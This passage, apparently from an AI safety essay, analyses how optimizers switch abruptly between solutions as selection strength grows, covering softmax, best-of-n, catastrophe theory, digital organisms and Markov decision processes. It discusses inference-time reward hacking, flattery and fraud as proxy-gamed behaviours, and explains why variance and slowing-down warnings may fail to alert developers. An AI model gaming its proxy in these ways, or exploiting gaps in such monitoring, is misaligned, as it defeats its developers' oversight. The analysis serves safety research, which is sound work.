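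With two basins and a finite β, the change is a steep rise rather than a true jump. Suppose a combination lock has N digits, a random guess gets each digit right one time in ten, and the right combination scores N points while any other scores nothing. Then p is 10⁻ᴺ and D is N. The switch comes at β ≈ 2.30 for every N, but its width, the range of β over which the probability of the right combination goes from 1% to 99%, is 9.19/N. That range is 1.54 to 3.07 for six digits and 2.26 to 2.35 for 100 digits. Water seems to freeze at one exact temperature because an enormous number of molecules change together. If the lock had as many digits as a glass of water has molecules, the width would be far too small to measure.

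In a quiz with N questions, a random guess is again right one time in ten, but each right answer earns a point on its own, so softmax treats every question separately. The share of right answers rises from 10% at β = 0 to 50% at β = 2.2 and 99% at β = 6.8, whether there are six questions or a million. A large, complicated solution therefore produces a sharp switch only if its parts earn points together and partial versions score badly. A chatbot that earns points for flattery can flatter in one sentence and not in the next, so its behavior can change gradually, as the quiz score does. A fraud that earns nothing until all its steps are in place is more like the lock, where the switch is sharp.

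### The variance of the score as a warning

Near a switch, an optimizer picks sometimes from one basin and sometimes from the other, so its scores should become more spread out. Under softmax this follows from an exact identity. A small increase in β raises the probability of solutions that score above the current average and lowers that of solutions below it, in proportion to their distance from the average. For any quantity g attached to the solutions, this gives

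rate of change of average g with β = covariance of g and the score

If g is the score, the right-hand side is the score's variance. If g is the true value, its average starts to fall when its covariance with the proxy turns negative.

When the rare basin has probability q, the difference between the basins adds D²q(1 − q) to the variance of the score. This term peaks at D²/4 when q is 50%, exactly at the switch. The heat capacity of a material is proportional to the same kind of variance, which is why it spikes at a phase transition.

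To judge how early a rise in variance could warn a developer, we need to compare it with the ordinary variation in scores. Suppose the scores within each basin follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the basins' average scores differ by D. The formulas for the switch still hold, and the total variance is σ² + D²q(1 − q). Take σ = 0.1, D = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶. At β = 6.9, halfway to the switch, the variance is 10% above its starting value. At β = 9.2 it has doubled, and at the switch it is 26 times the starting value. For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the variance doesn't double until β = 225.7, which is 98% of the way to the switch.

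These variances are exact, but a developer can only estimate them from samples. If q is 0.1%, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one solution from the rare basin. If they include none, the measured variance shows no rise. So the variance gives no warning until a rare solution has been sampled, and by then the developer could look at that solution directly. It would be easy to spot among thousands because its score is ten standard deviations above the rest. With 1,000 samples at each setting, the first rare solution is likely to appear about halfway to the switch for p = 10⁻⁶, but only about 97% of the way there for p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

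A small lead is harder to notice. If D equals σ, the variance rises by at most a quarter, and no single score looks unusual. A rise in the variance, like a step in the best score, can also come from a harmless improvement.

### Survival of the flattest

Randomness can also favor a lower peak over a higher one if the lower peak is broad enough. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues measured this in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time. An organism's score is how fast it replicates, and mutation adds the noise. Most mutations do serious damage on a narrow peak, but many do little on a broad one.

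The team started with 40 ancestors and evolved two strains from each in environments that differed only in their mutation rate. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) gives the rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome at each replication, over 1,000 generations. According to Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, the low-mutation strain ended up replicating at least 1.5 times as fast as its partner in 12 of the 40 pairs. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that it was more than ten times as fast in two of those pairs.

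The researchers then put equal numbers of the two strains together, 3,600 organisms in all, and repeated the contest at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the fast strain won at low mutation rates and the slow strain won at high ones. The rate at which the winner switched ranged from about 0.9 to 3.6 mutations per genome, depending on the pair. Unmutated organisms copied themselves at the same speeds throughout, so the mutation rate alone determined which peak the population ended up on.

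Wilke and Adami explain the result with a thought experiment. One in ten mutations is harmless to strain A and one in five is harmless to strain B, and the rest are fatal. A replicates 1.5 times as fast as B. A grows faster when few offspring carry mutations, but when nearly all of them do, B's offspring survive almost twice as often as A's, which more than makes up for B's slower copying. With these numbers, the two strains grow equally fast when 91% of offspring carry mutations.

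In their model, the ratio of A to B after a time t is the starting ratio times exp(t × the difference in growth rates). This is the softmax rule, with each strain's growth rate as its score and time as β. The switch between winners gets sharper over time because a small growth advantage takes time to produce a large difference in numbers. If B replicates once per unit of time on average, then after 100 units the winner changes gradually as the share of mutated offspring goes from about 83% to 99%. After 1,000 units, the change takes place between about 90% and 92%.

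Comas and colleagues repeated the contests with the same 12 pairs and confirmed the switch, but found that its position depends on the organisms' starting priorities. The software assigns these at random so that the organisms don't all request the processor at once, and the original team had used one fixed set for each pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for every contest, the average switch point for 3,600 organisms rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per genome. One pair no longer showed a clear pattern, and another switched at 0.5 instead of above 3. A careful measurement of the switch point under one set of starting conditions could therefore be badly wrong for another.

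The experiment is good evidence that noise can determine whether the strain on a broad peak or the one on a narrow peak wins. It is less informative about search, because both strains were present in large numbers from the start and neither had to find its peak during the contest. Replication speed was all that mattered, so there was also no separate true value that could get worse.

### Can true value change direction more than once?

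With one common basin and one rare one, stronger selection moves the average true value steadily from the common basin's value towards the rare one's. With more basins, the average could rise and then fall, as it has in several experiments on language models. If developers knew that nothing more complicated could happen, they could predict everything that followed once they had seen the average turn.

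Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem to this effect. They use "inference-time reward hacking" for cases where stronger selection among a model's outputs keeps raising the proxy score but lowers true value, with no change to the model itself. Let θ be the strength of selection (such as n), let x be the proxy score of the chosen solution, expressed as a percentile, and let p_θ(x) be the probability density of x at strength θ. The theorem has three assumptions:

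1. The density is strictly totally positive of order 2. That is, p_θ₁(x₁) · p_θ₂(x₂) > p_θ₁(x₂) · p_θ₂(x₁) whenever θ₁ < θ₂ and x₁ < x₂.
2. The derivative of ln p_θ(x) with respect to θ exists, is continuous in x, and is strictly increasing in x for each θ.
3. True value, as a function of x, is non-negative, bounded and not zero everywhere.

Average true value therefore has at most one turning point as θ increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

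The first assumption means that stronger selection always improves the odds of a higher-scoring solution against a lower-scoring one. The second means that at every strength, a further small increase helps higher-scoring solutions proportionally more. Best-of-n satisfies both. Its density is n·xⁿ⁻¹, and the derivative in the second assumption is 1/n + ln x, which rises with x. The third assumption allows true value to vary with the score in any way, as long as it stays bounded.

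We can test the theorem on four basins, each scoring higher than the one before and each much rarer. The first contains almost everything and has a true value of 0.5. The top thousandth of scores begins a good basin, with a true value of 1. The top millionth begins a bad one, with a true value of 0, and the top billionth begins another good one, with a true value of 1. Applying 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ at each boundary gives the average true value under best-of-n:

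| n | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 0.37 |
| 10 million | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.63 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 |

The average rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. All three assumptions hold, so the theorem is false as stated. Slightly smoothing the abrupt edges between basins would hardly change the figures, so the edges are not the cause. Softmax can produce the same pattern. If the four basins score 0, 3, 5 and 6, the average true value rises from 0.50 to 0.76 near β = 2.6, falls to 0.16 near β = 4.8 and then climbs towards 1.

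The proof goes wrong where it applies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states the theorem for a fixed function of x. If the function changes sign at most once, then its average under densities like these also changes sign at most once as θ increases. The proof applies this to the slope of average true value, which is the average of a product, true value times the derivative from the second assumption. For best-of-n that product is r(x) · (1/n + ln x), where r(x) is true value. At any given n it changes sign at most once as x increases, but it isn't a fixed function, because it contains n. Its sign changes at x = e^(−1/n), which moves towards 1 as n grows, so the theorem doesn't apply.

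Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold for best-of-n. They plot true value against the percentile of the proxy score and show that, as n grows, average true value can have fewer turning points than this curve but not more. If true value rises with the score up to some percentile and then falls, the average has at most one turning point, which is the result Khalaf and colleagues wanted. The four-basin curve goes up, down and up again, so the average can have up to two.

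The missing condition therefore concerns the proxy's errors, and a developer can't check it by knowing how the selection works. It may often hold over the range that people can test. Khalaf and colleagues built this condition into one of their experiments. They made the proxy equal to true value except among the top scores, where true value fell as the proxy rose. When they distorted the top 5% of 60,000 responses in this way, a softened version of best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

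The HedgeTune algorithm chooses such settings by using a sample of outputs with known true values to find where the slope of average true value is zero. If there is only one such point and average true value rises before it, that point is the best setting. The four-basin case has two, a peak near n = 6,200 and a trough near n = 6.9 million, and an algorithm that looks only for a zero slope could return either.

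The inverted example, with true values of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0, is more worrying for safety. The average falls to 0.01 at n = 10,000, recovers to 0.99 at ten million, and is back near 0 at ten billion. A developer who tested up to ten million would see the system fail and then recover. If the theorem were true, stronger selection could never make things worse again after that recovery.

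## Why a step-by-step learner can lag behind the optimum and then switch

Best-of-n and softmax can pick from any basin that has some probability under the base distribution. The gradient methods that train neural networks instead start from one solution and repeatedly make small changes that improve its score, so they never compare their own basin with the others. Such a learner can stay on a peak long after a distant peak has become higher, and move only when its own peak disappears.

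### A climber on two peaks

Let each solution be a single number x, with the proxy score

f(x, t) = −(x² − 1)² + t(x + 2)

At t = 0 there are two equal peaks, at x = −1 and x = 1, and the valley between them is one point lower. Increasing t raises the right-hand peak relative to the left-hand one, so an exact optimizer's choice of x jumps from about −1 to about 1 as t passes 0. The best score doesn't jump there, but its slope in t changes from 1 to 3.

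A climber starts on the left peak while t is negative, and t then rises slowly. The climber goes uphill whenever it can. The slope at x is −4x³ + 4x + t, and the curvature is 4 − 12x², which is negative on a peak. As t rises, the left peak moves right and the valley floor moves left, until they meet at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58) when t = 8/(3√3) (about 1.54). Beyond that value of t, the ground rises all the way from the climber's position to the right peak.

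| t | Climber's x | Climber's score | Best score | Curvature at the climber | Depth of the valley below the climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | −8.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.93 | 0.52 | 1.51 | −6.4 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | −0.84 | 1.07 | 3.06 | −4.4 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | −0.65 | 1.69 | 4.62 | −1.1 | 0.004 |
| just past 1.54 | 1.15 | 4.75 | 4.75 | −12.0 | – |

When the climber switches, its score jumps from 1.75 to 4.75. Someone who tracks only the proxy can see this jump but, as with any step in the score, can't tell from it whether the new solution is harmful.

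The climber also passes through every solution in between, so in principle an observer could catch it on the way, but there is little time to do so. Suppose the climber's speed equals the slope of the ground, which fixes the unit of time, and hold t at 1.55. The climber then takes about six units of time to go from x = −0.58 to x = 1. It spends about five of them moving slowly to x = −0.4, where little has changed, and covers the remaining distance in about one.

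Lowering t back below 1.54 doesn't reverse the switch. The climber stays on the right peak until t falls to −1.54, then moves from x = 0.58 to x = −1.15. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. A developer who sees bad behavior at t = 1.55 and turns t back to 1.5 will still see it. Restoring a copy of the climber saved before the switch would work, because the left peak exists again at 1.5.

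Some climbers never catch up with the optimum. In the earlier example with score 3x − x³, x = 1 remains a local peak however far the left edge of the range moves out. With the edge at −10, the best score is 970, but a climber at x = 1 still scores 2.

### Folds and cusps

A *fold* is a parameter value at which a local optimum disappears. The name comes from the graph of peaks and valley floors against t, an S-shaped curve that folds back on itself at t = 1.54 and t = −1.54. Folds are the simplest case in catastrophe theory, which René Thom developed in the 1960s to describe how gradual causes can have sudden effects.

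Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory*, describes a machine that behaves like the climber. It is a cardboard disk pinned to a board at its center, with two rubber bands attached to a point near its rim. The free end of one band is fixed to the board, and the free end of the other is moved by hand. The disk settles in a local minimum, or trough, of the energy stored in the bands, and these troughs correspond to the climber's peaks. In some places a small movement of the hand makes the disk swing right round. By then a second trough has existed for some time and has become deeper than the first, but the disk stays in the first until that trough vanishes.

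We can add a second control, c, to the two-peak example by changing the first term to −(x² − c)². The folds are then at t = ±1.54 × c^1.5. Lowering c from 1 to 0.25 moves them to ±0.19, and at c = 0 they meet at a point called a *cusp*. When c is negative, there is only one peak for every value of t.

An operator can use this to avoid the jump. Starting with the climber on the left peak at t = −1 and c = 1, the operator lowers c to −1, raises t to 1, and then returns c to 1. The climber ends up on the right peak without jumping. Zeeman notes that a liquid can turn into a gas without boiling in the same way, if its temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point.

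Real optimizers adjust far more than one variable. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, states Thom's theorem for two controls and any number of adjustable variables. Near any equilibrium, a smooth change of coordinates turns a generic landscape into the standard form of an ordinary point, a fold or a cusp. "Generic" roughly means typical, in that an arbitrarily small change can turn any exception into a typical case. At a fold, the curvature is zero in only one direction, even if there are a million variables.

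### The Maxwell and delay conventions

Catastrophe theorists use two rules for when a system switches. Under the *Maxwell convention* it switches at the tie, and under the *delay convention* it stays in its current state until the fold. Water can follow either rule. Zeeman points out that it normally boils and condenses at the same temperature, but with care it can be heated well past its boiling point before it turns to vapor.

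In 1979 the physicist Robert Gilmore worked out that which convention applies depends on the strength of the noise, the height of the barrier between the two states, and how fast the controls change. All three appear in the example if the climber gets random kicks. T is the strength of the kicks, scaled so that if t stays fixed for long enough, the climber's position follows the softmax rule with β = 1/T. The barrier is the depth of the valley below the climber. By Kramers' formula, a standard approximation from physics, the average wait before a crossing grows as exp(barrier/T).

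At the tie the barrier is 1. With T = 0.1, the average wait is about 24,000 units of time, and halving T raises it to about 540 million. The wait shrinks quickly as the barrier falls. With T = 0.1, it is about 300 units at t = 0.5 and 13 at t = 1.

When t rises steadily from 0 to 1.54 over 1,540 units of time, half of all climbers have crossed by about t = 0.57 if T = 0.1. If T = 0.02, half have crossed by about t = 1.3, much closer to the fold. If T is 0.1 but t rises a thousand times more slowly, the switch happens close to the tie. A real learner can therefore switch anywhere between the points given by the two conventions. Wilke's digital organisms switched near the tie because both strains were already present in large numbers, so no organism had to cross a valley first.

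A climber can also lose a peak that never disappears if the landscape moves too fast. If t stays at 0 and the whole landscape moves right at speed v, the climber's speed relative to the landscape is the slope minus v, the same as if t were −v. A climber on the right peak keeps up, a little behind the summit, as long as v is below 1.54. Above that speed, it falls behind, crosses the valley and ends up trailing the left peak. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) calls this rate-induced tipping and notes that the system doesn't lose stability beforehand. A proxy that changes too quickly could have the same effect on a learner.

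### Warning signs before a switch

A fold gives some local warning because a climber knocked off its peak takes longer to return as the curvature shrinks. This is called *critical slowing down*. In the example, a small displacement shrinks at a rate equal to the size of the curvature, which is 8 at the tie and 1.1 at t = 1.5, so recovery takes about seven times as long at t = 1.5.

The recovery rate near a fold is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*). Under steady noise, the climber's position also varies more as the fold approaches, and each position resembles the previous one more closely. The square-root law makes it possible to forecast the fold, because the square of the curvature should fall in a nearly straight line. The squared curvature is 19.5 at t = 1 and 1.19 at t = 1.5, and a line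 through those points reaches zero at t = 1.53, very close to the true fold.

A Maxwell point gives no such warning. The curvature at the left peak goes from −9.4 at t = −0.5 to −8 at the tie and −6.4 at t = 0.5, with no distinctive change when the right peak becomes higher. Raising the right peak so that it overtook the left one earlier would not change any measurement around the left peak. The slow decline in curvature points instead to the fold at t = 1.54.

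*Perestroikas of Shocks and Singularities of Minimum Functions*, by the mathematician Bogaevsky, classifies the points at which the global minimum of a generic function stops varying smoothly. At a typical one, two ordinary minima with full curvature tie, and an exact optimizer switches from one to the other. Folds, where a local minimum vanishes, usually happen at minima that are not the global one. In the example, the left peak was already three points below the best score when it vanished.

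A noisy climber may also switch before the warning becomes strong. With T = 0.1 and the 1,540-unit schedule, the curvature at the typical switch is still about three quarters of its value at the tie. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the method in ecology, concludes that shifts driven by chance may be impossible to predict.

The warning can be hard to see even before a true fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider an observer whose measurements mix the direction that is losing stability with another that is not. Suppose an alarm sounds when the variance has risen by 50%. If the observer measures only the direction that is losing stability, the alarm sounds with 44% of the distance to the fold remaining. If unrelated fluctuations make up 90% of the initial variance, it sounds with only 2.8% remaining, and if they make up 99%, with only 0.04%. An observer who ignores the mixture will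 also overestimate the distance to the fold.

They also analyze systems with inertia, which resemble optimizers that use momentum, where each step partly continues the last. Near the fold, the variance of the position still grows without limit, but the variance of the velocity stays constant. A developer who recorded only the size of each training step could therefore miss a slowdown that recording the network's position would reveal.

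Other systems show the opposite signs. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes basins that narrow as a parameter changes. Their sides steepen, so the variance falls and recovery gets faster even though a random escape is becoming more likely. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) cites documented shifts without detectable warning and warnings that no shift followed, and adds that changing, correlated noise can imitate critical slowing down. A lack of slowing down is therefore poor evidence that a learner will stay where it is.

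### Path-following algorithms and their jumps

Applied mathematicians often want to track a local optimum as a parameter changes, for instance to solve an easy problem and gradually turn it into a hard one. Path-following algorithms do this by starting each search from the solution at the previous parameter value. They therefore have the same difficulty as the climber, and their designers have had to decide what to do when the path ends.

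Gomez, Guddat and colleagues (2000), in *Curvas Criticas y Saltos en Optimizacion no Lineal*, set out a classification of what can happen along the way. It covers generic problems with one changing parameter and any finite number of constraints, which are limits on the allowed options. The points that matter are the critical points, which include local optima. There are five types:

1. At an ordinary point, the optimum moves smoothly with the parameter. Nearly all points are of this type.
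2. A constraint starts or stops holding the optimum back. The path usually continues with a kink, but it can end.
3. The curvature vanishes in one direction, as at t = 1.54 in the example. The path of local optima ends there.
4. The constraints that meet at the point become redundant or conflict, although there are no more of them than there are dimensions.
5. One more constraint meets at the point than there are dimensions, as when three straight edges pass through one point in a plane.

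The valley with two hollows from Still's example, where the options are the points under water, illustrates the fourth type. When the water falls to the bottom of the shallower hollow, the last option there disappears, and so does the local optimum. The other version happens when the water rises. A climber whose score increases to the right stops at the right-hand shore of the deeper pool and stays there even after a better pool appears beyond the ridge. It crosses only when the water covers the ridge, which may be long after the better pool appeared. A growing option space can therefore also produce a delayed switch.

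An algorithm can't get past a fold by taking smaller steps. Many path-following algorithms use Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move, so their steps become unreliable as the curvature approaches zero. The curve also turns back at the fold, so an algorithm that kept following it would return to lower values of t along the valley floor.

Guddat, Vazquez and Jongen (1990, *Pathfollowing with Jumps in the Set of Local Minimizers*) and Gomez and colleagues therefore build in an explicit *jump*. Near the turning point, the algorithm stops following the curve and runs an ordinary local search until it reaches another curve of local optima. In the example, it would set t to 1.6, climb from x = −0.58 and arrive at x = 1.16. This works only if some allowed options remain nearby, because the local search needs a place to start.

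A successful jump leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best one. These algorithms also don't jump at the tie at t = 0, because the path they follow continues smoothly through it.

### What carries over to neural networks

Neural network training follows slopes as the climber does, but it changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) instead of x. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares such training with a method that weighs all basins against each other. The network in the paper compresses six numbers into two, then estimates the original six from those two. Good solutions arrange the inputs as the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs, with an error of 0.069, while a hexagon represents all six, with an error of 0.048.

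Bayesian inference weighs all basins. It follows the same softmax rule, with the prior as the base distribution, the average fit to the data as the score and the number of training examples as β. Chen and colleagues' theory predicted that the preferred solution would change from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, it changed between 600 and 700.

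They then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. One set of runs used 1,000 examples and started near a four-sided solution. A second set started from 400 samples of the Bayesian distribution. The error often stayed level and then dropped suddenly as the network moved from one solution to another, but the researchers never saw a pentagon become a hexagon. They suggest that such a move may be possible but unlikely at each step, and that distance or a high barrier can prevent a switch that Bayesian inference would make.

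This supports the claim that a trained network can stay in a basin that is no longer the best. It doesn't demonstrate a delayed switch at a fold, because nobody slowly changed the number of examples during a run, and the sudden drops in error happened on a fixed landscape, where no basin can disappear. A network can also improve suddenly when it leaves a nearly flat region, so sudden shifts in trained agents aren't enough to identify a fold.

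A local peak in one dimension may be just a point on a slope when a second number can change too, so a larger network may have routes around a barrier that blocks a smaller one. Thom's theorem still limits how generic peaks can vanish when there are many dimensions, but neural networks often aren't generic in its sense. Many different settings of the weights can give exactly the same outputs, which leaves directions with no curvature, and zero curvature in such a direction doesn't mean that a fold is near.

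The noise in training also differs from the climber's uniform kicks because it varies with the data and the network's current parameters. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) says it is unclear how stochastic gradient descent relates to the Bayesian description, and that one theoretical link between them assumes there are no flat directions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyzes noisy descent with small steps, but warns that many networks contain functions that aren't smooth enough for this analysis and would need a separate theory. The formula for the climber's waiting time therefore gives no basis for predicting when a real network will switch.

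Exploration can make the switch happen sooner. A system trained by reinforcement learning tries different actions and learns from the rewards, so it can discover a distant strategy without passing through the bad ones in between. If it tries that strategy once in a million attempts, the delay depends mostly on how many attempts it makes.

Hysteresis also requires each version to start from the previous one. A network that is kept in training as the reward changes may stay in its old basin, but a new network trained from scratch has no old basin. Suppose new climbers start at random points between x = −1.5 and x = 1.5. At t = −1, when the left peak is still better, 41% of them end up on the right peak. The share rises to 50% at the tie, 67% at t = 1.5, and 100% past the fold.

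Fresh runs can therefore find a solution that the current network shows no sign of adopting. Ten such runs at t = −1 would have a 99.5% chance of finding the right peak at least once. If only a small fraction of starting points lead to the new basin, finding it takes many runs, just as best-of-n needs many draws to find a rare basin. A full training run also takes far more compute than sampling one more reply.

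## How many switches there can be, and how late the last can come

Developers can't test a system at every level of optimization power, so at some point they stop and hope that the behavior they have seen will continue. The last switch can come after a very long stretch without one, so developers can miss it even if they stop only after a long run of tests shows no change.

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, 2 points after 10 steps or 4 points after 1,000 steps. It discounts each step by a factor g between 0 and 1, so r points after k steps are worth r·gᵏ to it now. Raising g makes the agent plan further ahead by making later rewards count for more, but the agent always finds the best option for the current g.

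| g | 1 now | 2 after 10 steps | 4 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.94 | 1 | 1.08 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.0002 |
| 0.995 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| 0.9995 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.43 |

The agent switches to the second payment at g = 0.933 and to the third at g = 0.9993. In tests at any g from 0.94 to 0.999, it makes the same choice. A common rule of thumb is that the planning horizon is 1/(1 − g) steps, so those tests cover horizons from about 17 to 1,000 steps. The last switch comes at a horizon of about 1,430 steps.

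Even an observer who can score the third payment may wrongly conclude that it is falling further behind the second. It trails by 1.08 at g = 0.94 and by 1.88 at g = 0.995, but by only 0.51 at g = 0.999. Taking logarithms solves the problem in this case. The log of the ratio of the third payment's score to the second's is ln 2 + 990 ln g, which is linear in ln g, so the observer can predict the switch exactly from any two measurements.

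### Blackwell optimality

The three payments are a simple case of a finite *Markov decision process*. An agent in one of finitely many states repeatedly picks one of finitely many actions, receives a reward and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected discounted total reward from every starting state.

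The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some policy stays best for every g close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). Each policy's total is a ratio of two polynomials in g, because it solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain g. The difference between two policies' totals is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many values of g. There are finitely many policies, so their ranking can change at only finitely many values of g, and the set of best policies stays the same above the last of these. The *Blackwell discount factor* is the value of g above which every best policy remains best all the way to 1.

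Before that point, an earlier policy can become optimal again. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent chooses between 1 point now and a plan that gives 6 points after one step and loses 8 after two. With discount factor g, the plan is worth 6g − 8g², which is above 1 only when g lies between 0.25 and 0.5. So as g rises, the agent first takes the point, then switches to the plan, then goes back to taking the point.

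They also prove that two policies can swap places at any chosen values of g. The rewards of an N-step plan are the coefficients of a polynomial in g, and we can choose N coefficients to make the polynomial pass through N given points. Four states are enough for two swaps. For example, a plan with rewards of 0.9 now, 0.3000001 after one step and −0.2000002 after two is better than a single reward of 1 now when g is between 0.5 and about 0.999999. Moving the second swap even closer to 1 requires rewards with more decimal places, so a bound on the last switch must depend on how precise the rewards and probabilities are.

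Grand-Clément and Petrik derive such a bound. Suppose there are S states, and every probability and reward is a whole number divided by m, with no reward larger than r/m in size. The Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N)

with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S. The proof uses the fact that g = 1 is itself a root of the polynomial whose roots are the ties, and that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. With three states, m = 10 and r = 10, η is about 4 × 10⁻⁵². The bound therefore allows a last switch at a discount factor that begins with 51 nines.

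Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, showed that the last switch must come much earlier. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. For the same three-state problems, their bound on 1 − g is about 1/24,000, so the last switch comes before g = 0.99996.

In some constructed problems, the last switch comes almost as late as the bound allows. One with ten states works like a lottery. A ticket costs 19 points and wins if the agent gets through nine one-in-ten draws in a row, and a winner collects 1 point per step forever. The chance of winning is one in a billion and the prize is worth about 1/(1 − g), so buying a ticket pays only once the planning horizon passes 19 billion steps. In tests with horizons of up to 10 billion steps, the agent would never gamble. The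 lottery's switch comes when 1 − g is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, while the bound for problems of this size, with probabilities in tenths, rules out any switch once 1 − g is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Without random transitions, no agent faces odds like these, and the latest switch Allamigeon and colleagues can construct comes much earlier than the latest their bound allows. The bound can also be much too loose for a particular problem. Written as a decision process, the three-payment example has about 1,000 states, and the bound guarantees only that the last switch comes before a discount factor with about 300 nines, when it actually comes at 0.9993.

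Someone with a complete description of the process can find the best policy at g = 1 − η without searching for switches one by one. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can do this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the description. This works because the number of digits in η also grows only polynomially. The method needs the complete description, so someone who can only watch the agent's choices can't use it.

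### How many switches a short description can produce

We can bound the number of switches in a decision process by counting possible ties. When the best policy changes, the old one must tie with a policy that differs from it in a single state. Allamigeon and colleagues show that two such policies can tie at no more than S − 1 values of g, unless they are always equal. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies and 5,120 such pairs, so the best policy can change at no more than 46,080 values of g. Real problems may have far fewer changes, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

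If every score is a straight line in the parameter t, an option that loses the lead as t increases never regains it, because each new leader has a steeper slope than the last. A list of n options therefore allows at most n − 1 switches. This limit is weak when a short description defines an enormous list. Suppose each option is a string of 20 bits, read as a whole number k, with score 2kt − k². Option k leads while t is between k − ½ and k + ½, so the best string changes 1,048,575 times. At t = 524,287.5, all 20 bits flip at once as the best string changes from a zero followed by 19 ones to a one followed by 19 zeros.

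Katta Murty proved in 1980 that linear programs, in which both the score and the constraints are linear, can also have a number of breakpoints, where the best solution changes, that grows exponentially with the size of the program. The options form a solid with flat faces, and at least one best solution is always at a corner. As t varies, the best corner moves along the outline of the solid's two-dimensional shadow. An ordinary cube has 8 corners but at most 6 on its outline. In n dimensions a cube has 2ⁿ corners, and it can be distorted so that all of them lie on the outline. Thirty variables and 60 constraints can therefore produce about a billion best solutions.

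Finding the fastest route through a network is an easier problem, but the best route can also change very often. Suppose the travel time on each road is a linear function of some quantity t, such as the amount of traffic. In 1983 Patricia Carstensen proved that the number of times the fastest route changes as t increases can grow as n to a power proportional to log n, where n is the number of junctions. This growth is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

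These worst cases require carefully chosen numbers. Karl-Heinz Borgwardt proved in the 1980s that the average number of corners on the outline grows only polynomially for linear programs drawn at random from certain symmetric distributions. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng (2004) then showed that even a worst-case program has polynomially many corners on average after small random errors disturb its constraints, though the bound rises as the errors shrink.

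The last switch can come late even when there are few switches. The agent with three rewards switches only twice, whether the 4 points arrive after a thousand steps or a million, but the longer delay moves the last switch from g = 0.9993 to g = 0.9999993.

### Jumps between bit strings in a quantum optimizer

Physicists have argued about late switches in *adiabatic quantum optimization*, a method for finding the string of bits with the lowest cost. The machine stores the string in quantum bits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, and its energy is the cost plus the effect of a magnetic field that flips bits. Under a strong field, the lowest-energy state is an even mixture of all strings. The operator lowers the field to zero, where the lowest-energy state is the string with the lowest cost. If the field changes slowly enough, the machine stays in the lowest-energy state and ends with the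 right answer.

The difficulty is that the lowest-energy state can jump on the way. Amin and Choi (2009), in *First Order Quantum Phase Transition in Adiabatic Quantum Computation*, explain how. Once the field is fairly weak, the state gathers around one low-cost string and its neighbors. The field still lowers its energy a little, and it lowers it more if flipping single bits is cheap. To a first approximation, the energy near a string is

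cost − χh²

where h is the strength of the field relative to the cost and χ adds up 1/(cost of the flip) over all single-bit flips. A string in a broad valley has a large χ. It can therefore have a lower energy than the true optimum while the field is on and lose its lead only when h gets small. Wilke's digital organisms behaved in a similar way, with slow copiers on broad peaks winning at high mutation rates.

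The lead changes when h² equals the difference in cost divided by the difference in χ. Suppose each string has ten possible flips, which cost 5 each around the optimum and 1 each around its rival. Then χ is 2 for the optimum and 10 for the rival. If the rival costs 1 more than the optimum, the lead changes at h ≈ 0.35. If it costs only 0.1 more, it stays in the lead until h falls to about 0.11, so a better rival is overtaken later.

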